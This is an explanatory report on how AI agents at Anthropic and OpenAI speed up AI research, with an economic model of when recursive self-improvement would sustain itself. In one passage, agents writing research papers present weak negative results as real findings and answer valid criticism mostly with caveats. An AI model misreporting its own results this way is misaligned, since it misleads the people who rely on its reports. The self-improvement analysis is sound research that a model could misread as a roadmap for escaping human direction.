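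In the training-program task, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The 52-fold result shows that Claude improved greatly within a year at a task with an exact test, and that it is now far better than people at that task. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, since the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

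The figures for open-ended work depend on Claude's judgment. One copy of Claude decided whether another had succeeded at a coding task, and if both copies miss the same errors, the true success rate is lower than 76%.

To compare Claude with researchers, Anthropic found 129 moments in real projects when a person had chosen a direction that turned out badly. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then chose between Claude's proposal and the person's decision. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the second copy preferred Claude's proposal only about 20% of the time. If these rates are typical, researchers would have to choose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments for Mythos Preview to make the better choice at least half the time.

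Anthropic has also found that faster coding moves the delay to code review, because people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the same work takes 65% of the original time. The engineer then gets through only about one and a half times as much.

### OpenAI's research intern

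OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this assessment on its own measurements. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

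By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. Eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem, so the figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

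The agents also often needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Between January and August 2026, output of every type increased, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. This is weak evidence about whether the agents can plan, because deciding which experiment to run may take one sentence, while the code for it takes many pages. OpenAI says directly that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

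### Research without a score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do the part of research that people still do. They gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers' methods or results. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would any conference submission.

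Both agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

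The agents also had AI reviewers, which never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing work. In the model of proposer and evaluator, the reviewers worked fairly well as the evaluator, and the main weakness was the agents' role as proposer, because they could not turn a correct criticism into a better experiment.

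Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed at such research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and that model's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

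In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

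The agents in that experiment had a larger budget, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left so much of theirs unspent. A score gives an agent a reliable way to drop bad ideas and build on good ones. Without one, the agent has to decide for itself what counts as an answer.

How much this weakness slows AI development depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good only at engineering could still do most of the work. But even for routine progress, somebody has to choose which experiments get scarce computing time, and neither company claims that its agents can take over that choice.

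### When acceleration would sustain itself

Companies and researchers disagree about what to call this feedback. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or a system that improves without people. Anthropic uses the term for an AI that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says this has not happened yet. Under the broader definition used here, the process has begun if one counts a company's staff and models as a single system.

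In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their model is based on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same level of ability with half the training computation.

Three quantities decide the outcome. Let *a* be the percentage change in the pace of improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% and the AI's ability stays the same. Let *b* be the percentage change in that pace when the AI's ability rises by 1%. Finally, let *c* be the percentage rise in the AI's ability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

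*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Whether growth in algorithmic efficiency speeds up or slows down depends on the sum of two terms. The first describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In most industries that economists have studied, this term is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The second describes the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. If the two add up to 1.2, the percentage growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles, so the next doubling comes sooner. If they add up to 0.8, the growth rate falls by about 13% with each doubling, and progress slows down even though AI is helping.

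In this model, even fully automated research does not necessarily lead to Good's intelligence explosion, because the research slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × *c* > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to this score, so *c*, the gain in points divided by the fractional rise in efficiency, is about 6.5. For the product of the return to research, *c* and the effect of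 ability on research productivity to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

The actual gain in productivity is estimated at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

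At the lower rate, one extra point of ability leads to research that eventually adds about 0.56 of a point. That adds another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the first. The feedback more than doubles the effect of each outside improvement, but Turing would have called it subcritical because it dies away unless people keep supplying new improvements.

### How firm the estimate is

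The 9% estimate is probably too high as an average, because it relies on the staff's own estimate of a fourfold gain and assumes that research depends only on people's work. Research also needs chips, so making people four times faster does not make research four times faster. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

However, an average can obscure a recent rise. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points multiplied researchers' productivity by 1.25, and the last eight multiplied it by a further 3.2. The total gain is still fourfold, but each point added less than 3% in the first half and nearly 16% in the second, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

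The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. Some estimates cover only the initial training on text, and others cover the whole process of building a model. The table below recalculates the threshold for four estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
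|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the value they chose) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calculation is more useful for showing what the companies would have to measure than whether they have passed the threshold.

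Even if they pass it, the acceleration may be brief. Suppose training a model requires two calculations that each take half the computing time, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that calculation's time to zero would make training twice as fast, but any further speedup would have to come from the other. The Gemini kernel is a small example. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end unless AI also learns to improve the remaining parts.

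A shortage of chips could have the same effect, because researchers need them to test their ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

The time each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth, in which ability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. If successive generations of AI took 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. If no generation could take less than three months, ability might still grow faster than exponentially, but it could not become infinite by any date.

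Companies can also accelerate AI progress by selling better models and using the income to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model and say it is plainly already operating for individual companies. It could keep progress accelerating even if AI contributed nothing to research, although Yampolskiy would not count that as recursive self-improvement.

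### Where the companies stand on Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's scale for the division of work begins with an AI that adds no more than a compiler would. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini in 2025 fits his next step, where the AI improves a few components without noticeably speeding up the whole project.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI fit the third step, where the AI does a significant share of the work but the programmers' creativity drives progress. An 80% share of merged code is significant, and both companies say that people still set the direction.

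At the fourth step, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement. Anthropic's supervision experiment is an early sign of this, because the agents devised every experiment themselves. The two rejected papers are evidence that agents can't yet do the same without a score.

*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay reposted by Daily AI News, suggests that today's models are at the start of the process Yudkowsky described. This is a reasonable description of who does the work. But Yudkowsky's scale does not measure speed, and a company could reach its last step while progress slowed.

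### Whether general ability came first

At Anthropic, AI models had general ability before they visibly raised engineers' output. The company's early chatbots could answer questions on many subjects and write short pieces of code, but the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks that take about an hour and a half, and in 2025 the amount of merged code began to climb. General ability was therefore not enough to visibly raise output, and the models also needed to be better at programming.

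These dates don't establish an exact threshold, because the scaffold changed along with the model. Claude Code, which lets the model run code instead of just suggesting it, appeared in February 2025. Writing more code also doesn't necessarily mean making faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found AI made engineers less productive, so a real benefit may have begun later than the rise in merged code.

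AI models helped build AI well before they matched the people who built them. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel in Google's training software, although its language models were much weaker than those of 2026. Claude can speed up training code far more than a skilled person can, but it is still worse at choosing research problems. This is strong evidence against the claim that an AI must match its builders before it can improve on any of their work, though it doesn't show that such a system could replace them.

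It is harder to tell whether a narrow system could have started the process, because the companies' models were already general when they began to contribute. Before AlphaEvolve, researchers had used a more specialised AI system to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers, the main calculation in neural networks. Although AlphaEvolve is a general-purpose system, it did better, improving on the best known methods in 14 cases. But the earlier work shows that a narrow system could at least look for improvements to a calculation that AI depends on.

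Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration also does not include general intelligence. One version of their model separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ability appears in the condition. Algorithms could then improve at an accelerating rate while the AI's other skills lagged behind. They think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because it would probably centre on tasks whose results a computer can easily check.
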